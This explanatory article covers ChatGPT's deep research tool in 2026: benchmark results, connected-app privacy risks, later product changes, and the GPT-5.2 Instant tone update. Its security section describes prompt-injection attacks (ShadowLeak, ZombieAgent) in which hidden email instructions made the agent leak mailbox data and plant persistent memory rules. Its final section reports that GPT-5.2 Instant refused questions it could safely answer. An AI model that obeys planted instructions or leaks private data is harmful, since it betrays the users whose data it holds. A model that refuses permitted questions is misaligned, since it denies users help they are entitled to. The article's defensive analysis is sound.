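In November 2026, *DRBench Pro* (2026) still reported results for o3 Deep Research, which covered more of the required material than Perplexity's research model. Researchers probably keep using the o3 version because OpenAI made it available to developers, and running hundreds of tasks through a program is much easier than running them by hand in ChatGPT. As a result, the best-documented version of the tool is one that ChatGPT users stopped getting by default in February 2026.

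*QUEST* (2026) compares the current version of ChatGPT's deep research with other systems, including a research agent its researchers built. They gave 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks to four systems, and four people ranked the reports from best (1) to worst (4) without knowing which system had written which. By then, ChatGPT's deep research was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.2.

ChatGPT's reports had the best average rank, at 1.83, followed by Gemini's at 2.09, QUEST's at 2.29 and Tongyi DeepResearch's at 3.79. QUEST is the researchers' own system, so its third place counts in favour of the result. But the ranking covered readability, insight, comprehensiveness and how well each report followed the request. The four people weren't asked to open the links, so the ranking isn't evidence of whether the cited sources support the reports' claims.

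## Connected apps and the risk to private data

The February 2026 update let deep research connect to more apps, so it has more private data that it could leak. A single run can read private files and messages, read pages written by strangers, and send requests to outside websites and services. Together, these abilities are much riskier than any one of them alone.

In a hypothetical example, a pump maker secretly plans to buy a rival. A manager connects Gmail and Google Drive and asks deep research whether the price is fair. Deep research opens the draft offer in Drive, reads emails about the deal and searches the web for the rival's financial accounts. In the same run, it handles one of the company's most sensitive documents and dozens of pages and emails from people the manager has never met.

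### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in a page or message that a model wrongly treats as instructions from its user. The model receives the manager's request, the draft offer and a stranger's web page all as text, so it can follow the wrong instructions.

In the 2025 system card, OpenAI described two possible harms from planted text. The text can make an answer wrong, for instance by getting the model to recommend a particular product. It can also make the model reveal private information to an outsider, which security researchers call data exfiltration.

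Exfiltration depends on what Willison (2026) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The planted instruction arrives in the untrusted content, the model looks up the private data, and an outgoing request carries that data to the attacker. There would be little worth stealing if the manager's run couldn't read Gmail or Drive, and the attacker would never receive the price if the run couldn't contact anything outside ChatGPT.

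An agent can leak private data just by opening a web page, without sending anything that looks like a message. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a page sends its full address to the website, which often logs it, including any private details it contains.

OpenAI tested the original tool against prompt injection before release. Before it added protections, 30 of 986 text attacks and 18 of 161 attacks involving images succeeded. Afterwards, one of 985 text attacks and one of 181 image attacks succeeded. But all of these attacks tried to change the model's answer, for example by making it print "hacked" or advertise a website, and none tried to extract private data. OpenAI also expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

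### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

By 4 June 2025, deep research could connect to Gmail. Two weeks later, the security company Radware told OpenAI about a flaw it called ShadowLeak. Radware (2025) showed that an attacker could steal data from someone's mailbox by sending them an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient asked deep research to look through their inbox, the model followed the instructions and sent private details to the attacker. The recipient didn't have to open the email or click anything.

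The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer had almost no chance of noticing. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) warned that attackers could exploit any connected data source, not just Gmail. To prevent this kind of leak, OpenAI had barred the original tool from constructing arbitrary web addresses. Either OpenAI had loosened that rule by June or the attack got around it.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 email attack on deep research, evidently ShadowLeak, that worked 50% of the time in testing. An attacker can send the same email to many people. If ten employees received it and each ran a request similar to the one tested, the chance of at least one leak would be about 99.9% (1 − 0.5¹⁰), assuming the runs were independent.

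OpenAI patched the flaw in early August and told Radware about the fix on 3 September, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). The patch came about seven weeks after OpenAI learned of the flaw. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

In January 2026, Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent, an attack that built on ShadowLeak and exploited a weakness in ChatGPT's protections against prompt injection. ZombieAgent could also plant rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory to keep collecting information in later conversations, and it could spread to the user's email contacts. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) lists deep research among the affected tools and dates OpenAI's patch to December 2025, two months before the February update.

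The OECD entry also says that thefts had already occurred. This is doubtful, because the entry's summary was generated by AI and Radware's announcement describes no victims. A Radware vice president said that attackers were "already exploiting" how little companies can see of what AI agents do, but gave no examples. Radware sells security products, so it has a reason to sound alarmed. But the danger was almost certainly real, because OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak and published a success rate for the email attack.

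### Leaks without an attacker

Private information can also leak through ordinary searches. In the pump example, deep research might search for the rival's debts, then for recent sale prices of pump makers, then for redundancy law in the country where the rival has its factory. Each search looks harmless, but someone who saw all three could guess that a buyer was planning a takeover and job cuts.

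*MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies this problem in research agents that combine company documents with web searches. It measures whether an observer who sees only the searches can guess the research questions, answer questions about the private documents, or state true facts about them unprompted. An agent can leak a document piece by piece, even if no single search reveals much.

According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use information in a conversation to write web searches, although some connected sources restrict web access.

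Information can also pass from one app to another. In Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a security blogger connected Outlook and a custom MCP server to deep research and pointed out that email data could end up in a query to the server. Whoever runs the server would then receive that data, and nobody approves each query.

### What read-only access prevents

Deep research can only read from connected apps, so it can't send an email from the manager's account, delete the draft offer or share the file with someone else. This prevents a lot of damage, whether from an attack or the model's own mistakes.

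But read-only access doesn't prevent disclosure. Once the model has read the price in the draft offer, it can send the price out in a web search, a web address or a query to another app, without changing anything in Google Drive. ShadowLeak also needed only to read the mailbox and contact an outside address. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page about a stricter security setting, warns that read actions "can still act as sources of sensitive data".

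A search in another app also counts as a read action, even though it sends the search terms to whoever runs that app. OpenAI treats this risk inconsistently in its guide for developers using the older o3 and o4-mini versions. It requires them to turn off approval of individual MCP requests, on the grounds that human review adds less value for read-only actions. But it also warns that "read-only" servers can return planted instructions, and advises developers to log and review what the model sends.

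The user's own permissions in Google Drive still apply, so deep research can't read the draft offer when a junior employee runs it. Those permissions don't protect the offer when the manager runs it, because the manager has access to the file.

According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT also keeps the credentials for connected accounts out of the model's input, which makes it harder to steal them with planted text. This helps protect the account, but not the documents the model reads through it.

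### Administrators' controls

Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can decide which roles may use each app and, for many apps, which read and write actions to allow. The pump maker could let its finance team use a financial database but block Gmail for everyone.

New apps are generally off by default in Enterprise and Edu plans but on in Business plans, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Business administrators can turn an app on or off only for the whole workspace. A small firm without security staff may therefore start with looser settings than a large one.

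OpenAI doesn't verify custom apps. When it advertised connections to "any MCP or app" in February, that included servers it had never checked.

Since 16 October 2026, some Enterprise administrators have also had content controls for Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. One option excludes Outlook emails with certain sensitivity labels. If the pump maker used Outlook and labelled its emails about the deal, this option could keep those emails from ChatGPT while letting it read the rest of the mailbox, including any unlabelled email about the price.

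On the same day, OpenAI retired administrator-managed sync, which had copied selected files into a searchable index in advance. Restricting an app's live actions had not necessarily blocked access to those copies, so retiring sync removed one way administrators could wrongly believe they had blocked a source.

Eligible Enterprise and Edu administrators can also get records of requests to apps and the apps' responses. These records might help them investigate a leak like ShadowLeak, but only after the data has been taken. Coverage varies by app.

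People with personal accounts may have a simpler control. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before ChatGPT reads from an app, and an "Allow read actions" setting, which lets it read without approval. OpenAI doesn't explain how "Always ask" works during a deep research run, when the user may be away for half an hour.

### Site restriction and checks on outgoing requests

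If the manager limits the web research to a government company register and a stock exchange, the run can read fewer strangers' pages, so attackers have fewer places to plant instructions. But site restriction doesn't filter the manager's inbox, and ShadowLeak arrived by email.

To prevent leaks, ChatGPT compares the exact web address it is about to open with an index of public addresses that OpenAI built without using anyone's conversations. OpenAI announced this check in January 2026. If the address is already in the index, it probably doesn't contain the user's private data, so ChatGPT can open it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on lists of approved sites partly because even a trusted site can forward visitors to an untrusted one.

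In March, OpenAI said this protection, called Safe Url, also covered deep research's searches and page visits. It reported that most attacks it knew of failed before Safe Url was needed, because the model refused to follow the planted instructions. Safe Url is for cases where the model follows them.

OpenAI doesn't rely on a filter to catch every planted instruction, because a well-written one can look like a normal business email and be as hard to recognise as a lie. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie convincingly, so the worker's employer limits how much the worker can give away.

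Checking outgoing requests doesn't stop prompt injection itself, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out. Planted text could still make the model call the rival's accounts healthy when they aren't. According to the same post, the protection works only where OpenAI's developers have remembered to use it. It might not catch the pump maker's three searches, since none of them has to include anything copied from the draft offer.

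### Lockdown Mode

On 13 February 2026, three days after the deep research update, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people with unusually high security needs. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) gives executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples. Lockdown Mode was first available on Enterprise, Edu and plans for healthcare and teachers. OpenAI began extending it to personal and self-serve Business accounts on 4 June.

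Lockdown Mode limits the ways data can leave. Web browsing, for example, uses stored copies of pages, so it sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network.

The mode turns deep research off completely. OpenAI says it disables some features because it can't give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them. A deterministic guarantee comes from a fixed rule in the software rather than from a model's judgement, which planted text might influence. Disabling deep research suggests that OpenAI couldn't offer such a guarantee while keeping the tool available, but it doesn't mean that the tool routinely leaks data.

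Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because it blocks ways for private data to get out and doesn't rely on a model to decide what is safe. He also pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. Both are probably right, since few people are targeted by determined attackers, though a company planning a secret takeover might be.

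Some risk remains with the mode on. Planted text in a stored page or uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and administrators may have left some apps available. OpenAI says the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* acknowledges more broadly that some network-connected features introduce risks, especially prompt injection, that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations".

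OpenAI's developer guide recommends separating public and private research when the data is sensitive. Developers can research the public web first, then start a second run that can read private data but not the web. The manager could do something similar in ChatGPT by disconnecting all apps, running deep research on the rival's public accounts and downloading the report. They could then upload the report and the draft offer to a chat in Lockdown Mode, which still accepts files. This takes more work, and ChatGPT can't search the live web to answer questions about the offer. But even if the public report contained planted text, an attacker would find it much harder to use that text to extract the price.

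### Apps available by default

Between June and December 2026, OpenAI changed how its help page describes access to apps.

| | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a run | The user chooses websites, uploaded files and connected apps | The user can choose websites or files, and eligible connected apps are available automatically |
| Compatible apps | All ChatGPT apps, subject to plan and workspace | Only apps that support deep research |
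| During a run | The user can change the sources | The user can change the sources |

The new arrangement is more convenient. If the manager forgets to select Google Drive, deep research can still find the draft offer, so the report is less likely to miss the actual price.

The drawback is that deep research can have access to private data the task doesn't need. Suppose the manager later asks it to compare hotels for a conference. Under the June rules, the run couldn't read Gmail or Drive unless the manager selected them. Now both may be available while the model reads dozens of hotel websites, any of which could contain planted instructions, and the manager has to act to avoid that risk.

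"Available" doesn't mean that every run reads every app. OpenAI's current page still lists only the public web and uploaded files under "Default", which seems inconsistent with automatic access to apps. Most likely, ChatGPT can use the apps when they seem relevant, but OpenAI doesn't explain how ChatGPT decides.

OpenAI introduced the tool in June with the words "all while keeping you in control", which it has since removed. It still recommends deep research to people who want "explicit control over which sources are used". That description is fair for websites, but the surest way to control an app's access is to disconnect the account before a run that doesn't need it. Changing the app's permission setting doesn't disconnect it, and disconnecting it doesn't delete private information already in old chats.

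## Deep research from March to December 2026

Within a month of updating deep research in February 2026, OpenAI gave ordinary ChatGPT chats similar controls, so they could show a plan and accept corrections partway through an answer. Deep research itself changed less. OpenAI removed the old version in March, added a medical version in April, and in September brought deep research to ChatGPT's agents for longer work.

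### Planning in ordinary chats

On 5 March, 23 days after the deep research update, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a new version of its slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI, the model could show an "upfront plan of its thinking" in ChatGPT, and users could redirect it while it was answering.

For example, the manager of a housing association might ask deep research what it would cost to replace the gas boilers in its flats with heat pumps. If the research plan starts with prices for detached houses, the manager can interrupt and explain that the buildings are blocks of flats, instead of waiting for the wrong answer and asking again.

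With deep research, the manager could have corrected this before the search began, because ChatGPT lets the user edit the research plan first. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar pause for approval in GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the manager has to be watching when the plan appears. This is easier in a chat than in a run that can last half an hour.

OpenAI also promised better web research, "particularly for highly specific queries", but gave no figures in the release note. A model must also support its claims with the pages it finds, and in the PwC citation test GPT-5.4 supported fewer of its claims than GPT-5.2 did.

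Other parts of the February design also appeared elsewhere in ChatGPT. On 8 June, OpenAI added a table of contents to web conversations of more than five responses. It also introduced a full-screen editor for reports and other long writing, with downloads and a table of contents. In October, GPT-6 began answering while still searching, adding findings as they came in, whereas deep research users wait for the finished report.

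None of these notes mentions an equivalent of deep research's option to limit research to named websites. That option may now be the best reason to choose deep research for a question that an ordinary chat could handle.

### The end of legacy mode

After the February update, OpenAI kept the older version of deep research available as "legacy mode". On 19 March, it announced that it would remove this mode on 26 March, 44 days after the new version came out. Past conversations and results would remain accessible, and the new version would not change.

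A week's notice is short for anyone who relied on the old mode for repeated work. Suppose the housing association had used it every month to track heat pump prices. After 26 March it could still read its old reports, but it could no longer run the same request in both versions. If the April report showed prices 10% higher, prices might have risen, or the new version might have searched different shops.

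Legacy mode, the old way of running deep research, is different from legacy models, which are older models that users can still select in the new version. OpenAI's help page still listed legacy models as an option in December.

That choice is limited because OpenAI keeps retiring models. It removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June and scheduled o3's removal for 26 August. It generally keeps a model for 90 days after releasing a successor. The notices don't cover deep research separately, but they probably apply to it. If so, ChatGPT users can no longer run the o3 version from 2025 or the GPT-5.2 version from February 2026.

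### Deep research for clinicians

On 22 April, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version for verified clinicians in the United States. OpenAI lists "deep research across medical literature" among its features, along with clinical search, citations and help earning continuing education credits. Clinicians who already use ChatGPT get it as a separate workspace under the same login.

This could help in cases like the earlier sleeping pill example, where a search limited to three regulators missed a large journal study.

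The release note doesn't list the journals or databases covered, or specify whether the tool reads full articles or only abstracts. This matters in medicine because an abstract might report the rate of falls among all patients, while the rate for people over 75 appears only in a table in the full article. The note also includes no accuracy test, so clinicians have as much reason as other users to check the citations.

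In September, OpenAI added a plugin for these clinicians, a package of nine apps that search public sources for information on clinical trials, medicines and similar subjects. The apps are read-only and don't open patient charts. OpenAI warns clinicians not to include protected health information in the searches, which go to outside sources. A search that combines a rare disease, an age and a small town could identify a patient even without a name.

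Deep research may not be able to use all nine apps. OpenAI says on the help page that an app isn't available for deep research just because a plugin includes it.

### What Work and Codex are

On 9 September, OpenAI announced deep research for ChatGPT Work and Codex, two agents available alongside ordinary conversations, which it calls Chat. This was the largest change to deep research since February.

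Work is for long tasks that end in a finished product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the 9 July launch announcement, describes an agent that gathers information from apps and files, breaks a project into smaller steps and can continue for hours. It can produce documents, slides, spreadsheets and web apps. The user can follow its progress, answer its questions, change its direction and approve important actions.

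Codex is OpenAI's agent for software development. OpenAI used Codex technology to build Work after many people began using the agent for other jobs. When Work launched, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, and more than 1 million people used it for work outside software development. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, a help page from late 2026, Codex remains dedicated to software, while Chat is for quick help and everyday questions.

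A manager at the housing association might ask Chat what a heat pump is, use Work to turn a folder of suppliers' quotes into a budget, and have a programmer use Codex to fix the software that records tenants' energy use.

### Starting a run in Work

Users start deep research in Work by typing "@Deep Research" or explicitly asking for it. It can use the web, the user's files and supported connected apps. OpenAI offered it on the web, in the desktop app and on phones to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu users who had access to Work. Free and Go users did not get it, although OpenAI had made Work available on every plan in the desktop app.

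The table compares this version with the one in Chat, using the September announcement and the December help page.

| | Deep research in Chat | Deep research in Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to start | Tools menu, sidebar or "/Deepresearch" | "@Deep Research" in Work, or an explicit request |
| Limiting the run to chosen websites | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Editing the plan first | Yes | Not mentioned |
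| Steering during the run | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Report in a full-screen viewer, with downloads | Editable document, presentation, spreadsheet or website |
| Usage | Separate deep research limits | Shared Work and Codex allowance, or credits |

The right-hand column may have gaps only because the announcement is just two paragraphs long. Work lets users redirect it, so someone could at least ask it to use only government websites. A written request is less reliable than a setting, though, because the model might overlook it during a long run.

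Work could research a subject and write a report before September. OpenAI doesn't explain what deep research adds, but the promise of "an editable document with citations" suggests a more thorough search and closer attention to sources. A plain request for "a summary of the heat pump market" may get only Work's ordinary research, so anyone who needs more than that should ask for deep research by name.

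### Documents, slides, spreadsheets and websites

In Chat, a user can download a deep research report as a Word file and edit it elsewhere, while in Work the result is editable from the start. OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work* shows a user highlighting a sentence in a document and selecting "Ask", which is quicker than describing where the sentence is.

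Editing can also make a correct citation inaccurate. Suppose the housing association's report says that heat pumps cut heating bills by 12% in a trial of new houses, and links to the trial. The manager shortens this to "heat pumps cut heating bills by 12%". The linked page still contains the figure, but the claim now includes old blocks of flats, which the trial didn't test. After changing a cited sentence, the editor needs to compare it with the source again.

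This kind of shortening is more likely in a presentation, because slides have little room for conditions. It is probably safest to create the full document first, check it, and then turn it into slides.

A spreadsheet can be easier to check than a report because each row has one figure, with its source in the next column. But a grid makes the model more likely to fill cells without evidence, so the manager should ask it to leave those cells empty. Separate columns for the source, the date and the type of building would also help.

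The website option uses Sites, a feature for making interactive websites and small web apps. The housing association could publish a page where tenants compare heating systems. OpenAI says ChatGPT can update a Site as the underlying information changes, which would keep prices current. But a figure somebody checked in September might be different in November, so someone would need to check the page again after each update.

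Publishing research that drew on internal files could expose confidential details, such as a supplier's quote. OpenAI turned public publishing off by default when it launched Sites for Enterprise workspaces, and an administrator has to enable it.

Work can also act inside connected apps, whereas deep research in Chat only reads from them. The September announcement doesn't specify whether the research stage in Work is read-only too. Under a safeguard called Auto-review, OpenAI's most advanced models check important actions involving connected tools before they happen. That should catch some mistakes and attacks, but it relies on a model's judgement, so it is a weaker protection than read-only access.

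### Two ways of counting usage

Deep research in Chat has its own limits. Users can see how many tasks they have left, and on plans with a fixed monthly allowance, the count resets every 30 days from the date of first use. Someone who makes their first request on 5 October gets a new allowance on 4 November, even if they used most of the old one on 3 November.

Runs in Work draw on the user's existing allowance for Work and Codex, or on credits. OpenAI says usage varies with how much work a task requires. The September announcement doesn't include an estimate of how much a typical research run uses.

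Suppose the housing association wants to know whether a particular grant covers flats, and how heat pump costs compare across ten countries. Each question would use one task from the allowance in Chat, but in Work the second would probably use several times as much as the first.

Limiting the number of tasks therefore encourages people to pack several questions into one request, while charging by the amount of work removes that incentive. Narrower requests might also improve the citations, since the PwC experiment found lower citation support when models searched more. But nobody has tested whether people write narrower requests in Work.

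Because research and coding share an allowance, programmers who use much of it on research have less left for coding. Deep research in Chat didn't reduce the allowance for coding. But OpenAI left the limits in Chat unchanged, so people with access to both versions could do more research in total. On 29 October, OpenAI also doubled the Work and Codex allowance on its $100 and $500 Pro plans.

### A missing announcement

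The September announcement was in OpenAI's release notes on 10 September but was gone from the 30 October version. That version still included two other entries from the same day as the announcement, one on voice limits and one on file sharing.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the entry is missing. It does edit old notes, and at some point it updated an August entry to say that Work doesn't include restaurant reservation search. The missing entry could mean that OpenAI withdrew deep research from Work and Codex, delayed the release, or removed the text by mistake.

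The help pages don't make clear whether deep research is available in Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help articles from mid-November, lists several articles about Work but only one about deep research. That article covers deep research in ChatGPT, and even its December version doesn't mention Work or Codex. The easiest way for a subscriber to check is to type "@Deep Research" in Work and see whether the tool appears.

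### The tool in December 2026

In early December, OpenAI's help page still listed all the main features from February: site restriction, plan editing, mid-run steering and the full-screen viewer with its downloads. The biggest change since June is that eligible connected apps are available automatically.

OpenAI tells users who want to restrict research to chosen websites to leave the priority option off, so it seems to be off by default. A manager who adds the energy ministry's website only as a suggestion could therefore exclude all other sites by accident. OpenAI also tells users to select the Sites button "if it's available", so some people may not have this control.

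The page doesn't name the model. It describes deep research as "powered by the latest models for fast, accurate results" but gives no test results for accuracy. The ranking in *QUEST* dates from when the tool ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, OpenAI moved paid users' chats to the newer GPT-6 Sol and began moving Free and Go chats to GPT-6 Luna. If deep research follows the same division, users on different plans could get reports from different models.

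This makes the reports harder to compare over time. If the housing association repeats a request after six months, the websites, the search results and the model may all have changed. Selecting a named legacy model would keep the model the same for a while. Saving the finished report with the date, the plan and, if ChatGPT displays it, the model would also help.

There is little sign of a new version in late 2026. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a partly Filipino version of its release notes, covers 10 to 13 November. It lists a payment feature, a hub for businesses and the retirement of two older voice modes, but does not mention deep research. The help page's text was also the same on 27 November and in early December.

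### Similar features in other tools

Research prototypes such as *Cocoa* and *Magentic-UI* had offered editable plans before February 2026, and OpenAI had tried steering in a narrower product, shopping research, which it introduced on 24 November 2025, 11 weeks before the deep research update. A user looking for a quiet vacuum cleaner for a small flat could answer clarifying questions, then guide the research with feedback while it was running. The tool then produced a buyer's guide with options, trade-offs and links. The principle is the same as in redirecting a long report, but giving feedback on products is simpler because the user only has to recognise what they like.

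Google's Gemini, a commercial rival, also plans its research. Coursera's guide *What Is ChatGPT Deep Research?* says Gemini devises plans and brings in material from Google Docs and Sheets, while ChatGPT combines web sources and users' files into cited reports. This contrast no longer holds, because ChatGPT now also proposes a plan and can read Google Drive. The guide is undated, so it doesn't show which company offered planning first.

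## The GPT-5.2 Instant update and its successors

The other update of 10 February 2026 changed how ChatGPT wrote everyday answers. OpenAI had adjusted the Instant model's tone 19 days before this update, and it replaced the model three weeks after it.

### From December to February

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a week after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and asked employees to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'*. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users had complained that its answers felt "cold and clinical", according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*. In November OpenAI made GPT-5.1 more conversational and offered eight preset personalities.

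GPT-5.2 Instant was supposed to keep GPT-5.1's warmer manner. OpenAI reported that early testers had noticed clearer explanations with the important information near the top, and it promised nearly the same improvements in February. On 19 December, OpenAI added settings that let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emojis, headings and lists.

On 22 January OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone. The February update made it "more measured". The second change looks like a partial correction of the first, although a model can be both and OpenAI didn't describe it as a correction.

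On 13 February, three days after the Instant update, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5. It had given about two weeks' notice. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but people who had kept using it in ChatGPT because they liked its manner had to choose another model. GPT-5.1 was one option until OpenAI retired it on 11 March.

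### What OpenAI promised on 10 February

In its release note, OpenAI promised answers that were "more measured and grounded in tone" and better suited to the conversation. It also promised clearer, more relevant answers to advice and how-to questions, "more reliably placing the most important info upfront". Altman said of the update, "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

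In an invented example, someone asks how to unblock a kitchen sink. One possible answer is:

Blocked sinks are frustrating, but you've got this! The usual cause is grease that has cooled in the pipe. You can cover the overflow with a wet cloth and plunge about ten times. It isn't safe to plunge if you've already poured in drain cleaner, because the cleaner can splash into your eyes.

An answer closer to OpenAI's description would be:

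If you've already poured in drain cleaner, it isn't safe to plunge, because the cleaner can splash into your eyes. Otherwise, you can cover the overflow with a wet cloth and plunge about ten times. The usual cause is grease that has cooled in the pipe.

The second version leaves out the cheerleading and puts the warning before the step it applies to. Someone following the first version line by line might have started plunging before reaching the warning. The new order makes the answer safer to follow but no more accurate, since the advice is the same in both.

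Deciding what is most important is also hard. Many people with a blocked sink haven't used drain cleaner, so the second answer opens with a warning they don't need. Within a month, OpenAI promised to remove unnecessary caveats from the start of answers.

### Changing the model or its instructions

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI writes one for ChatGPT, and developers who use the API write their own. Removing new instructions from the system prompt brings back the old behaviour, because the model itself hasn't changed. Further training alters the numbers inside the model, so it can answer differently even when the instructions stay the same.

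Either method can affect tone and order. An OpenAI developer guide to the later GPT-6.2 Astra model includes a sample prompt with the instruction "Cover the key points up front". ChatGPT users can put a similar sentence in their custom instructions.

OpenAI titled its note on the January change "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", so the change was to the system prompt. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its list of changes for developers, has no entry for that date, which makes sense because ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't apply to other companies' software.

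The February change was almost certainly to the model itself. OpenAI announced it for both ChatGPT and the API, and according to the changelog, it pointed the model's API name to a newer version. A week earlier, when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster for developers, it said the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) were unchanged. It didn't say this about the 10 February update. OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained the new version, and it may have edited ChatGPT's system prompt at the same time.

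### An API name that moves

Developers accessed GPT-5.2 Instant under the name gpt-5.2-chat-latest, which pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using. When OpenAI replaced that version on 10 February, every program that used the name got the new one.

Suppose an online shop uses the model to compare three kettles, and its software displays only the last sentence of the answer because the model usually puts its recommendation there. If the new version recommends a kettle in the first sentence and ends with a remark about limescale, customers will see that remark instead of the recommendation, even though the shop hasn't changed anything.

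Developers can usually protect themselves from such changes by using a snapshot, a fixed version of a model with its own name. When OpenAI moved the names of several audio models to newer versions in January, it listed the older snapshots for developers who needed them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat*, the reference page for this model, explains that snapshots keep behaviour consistent but lists only the name gpt-5.2-chat-latest, so developers apparently had no way to stay on the December version.

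In the April 2026 copy of the page, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 for most API use and offered the chat model for trying out its latest improvements. That is sensible advice for the kettle shop. Researchers have a related problem, because tests of gpt-5.2-chat-latest from January and late February tested two different models.

The name became even less specific on 5 May, when OpenAI introduced plain "chat-latest", which at first pointed to GPT-5.5 Instant. On 6 August OpenAI moved it to the latest ChatGPT model for Plus and Pro subscribers, apparently an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who chose the name in May could have moved to a new generation of model without changing their code.

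### Evidence on the February version

OpenAI published no measurements with the February update. The release note doesn't include test scores, how often users preferred the new answers, or before-and-after examples. The Decoder reported OpenAI's description and Altman's remark without testing the model.

The best outside evidence comes from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the February version joined its text ranking on 21 February. Arena listed it as gpt-5.2-chat-latest-20260210, and the date in that name identifies which version the score is for.

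According to Aigazine, a little-known site, the model came fifth in Arena's text ranking with a score of 1478 after more than 2,300 votes, 40 points above "the earlier GPT-5.2". Later data fit that placing. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a bank's summary of Arena's data from 8 April, puts the model eighth, but three of the seven models above it joined the ranking after 21 February, and without them it would still have been fifth.

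Arena turns votes into scores with a statistical model in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, the formula is:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

With a gap of 40 points, about 56 of every 100 people who compared the two models and picked a winner would choose the higher-scoring one. With 2,300 votes, chance could move a score by very roughly 14 points in either direction, so the lead is probably real. It is also small enough that many users wouldn't notice it in a day's use, which fits Altman's description.

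The 40 points probably don't measure the effect of the February update. Arena's December log lists "gpt-5.2" and "gpt-5.2-high" in the text ranking, but not the December version of gpt-5.2-chat-latest. When GPT-5.2 came out, Willison identified gpt-5.2-chat-latest as the Instant model and thought plain gpt-5.2 was probably Thinking. If the "earlier GPT-5.2" is one of the models in Arena's December log, the comparison is between two different products, and the December version of Instant might have had the same lead. A fair test would compare the December and February versions of Instant directly, but nobody seems to have published one.

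Complaints are also hard to attribute to the February version. The "cold and clinical" criticism was about GPT-5, and no established outlet seems to have reported specifically on users' reactions to the new tone. The clearest criticism of GPT-5.2 Instant came from OpenAI itself when it announced the next model three weeks after the update.

### What a preference vote can show

A vote records which of two answers someone preferred when they read them, which is useful for judging an update to tone. If people keep choosing one model's answers without knowing which model wrote them, they probably find those answers more pleasant or more helpful.

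Votes are much worse at measuring accuracy. In March OpenAI published GPT-5.2 Instant's answer to a question about the biggest signing of baseball's 2025–26 offseason. The model named Juan Soto's deal with the New York Mets and confidently gave four reasons why it mattered. The answer put its main point in the first sentence, as OpenAI had promised in February, but the point was wrong because Soto had signed in the previous offseason. A voter who didn't follow baseball could easily have preferred this answer to a correct but clumsier one.

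A single vote also doesn't show why someone preferred an answer. Someone comparing the two sink answers might choose the second because the warning comes first, because it is shorter, or because they dislike exclamation marks. In May 2026 Arena reported that, in one type of comparison, voters favoured whichever model was on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases.

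The ranking is also a poor guide to which model to use for difficult work. In the April list from MUFG, the February version of GPT-5.2 Instant was eighth and GPT-5.4 was sixteenth, although a version labelled "GPT 5.4 High" came sixth. That month OpenAI was telling developers to use GPT-5.4 for most purposes. The ranking and OpenAI's advice can both be right if people who ask everyday questions on Arena like the chat model's manner, while developers need a model that can handle long jobs.

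### GPT-5.3 Instant

GPT-5.3 Instant replaced GPT-5.2 Instant as the everyday model on 3 March. In its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the older model could sound "cringe" or preachy, make unwarranted assumptions about people's feelings, and refuse questions it could safely answer. The February update had made GPT-5.2 Instant more measured and better suited to the conversation, but it evidently left a good deal to fix.

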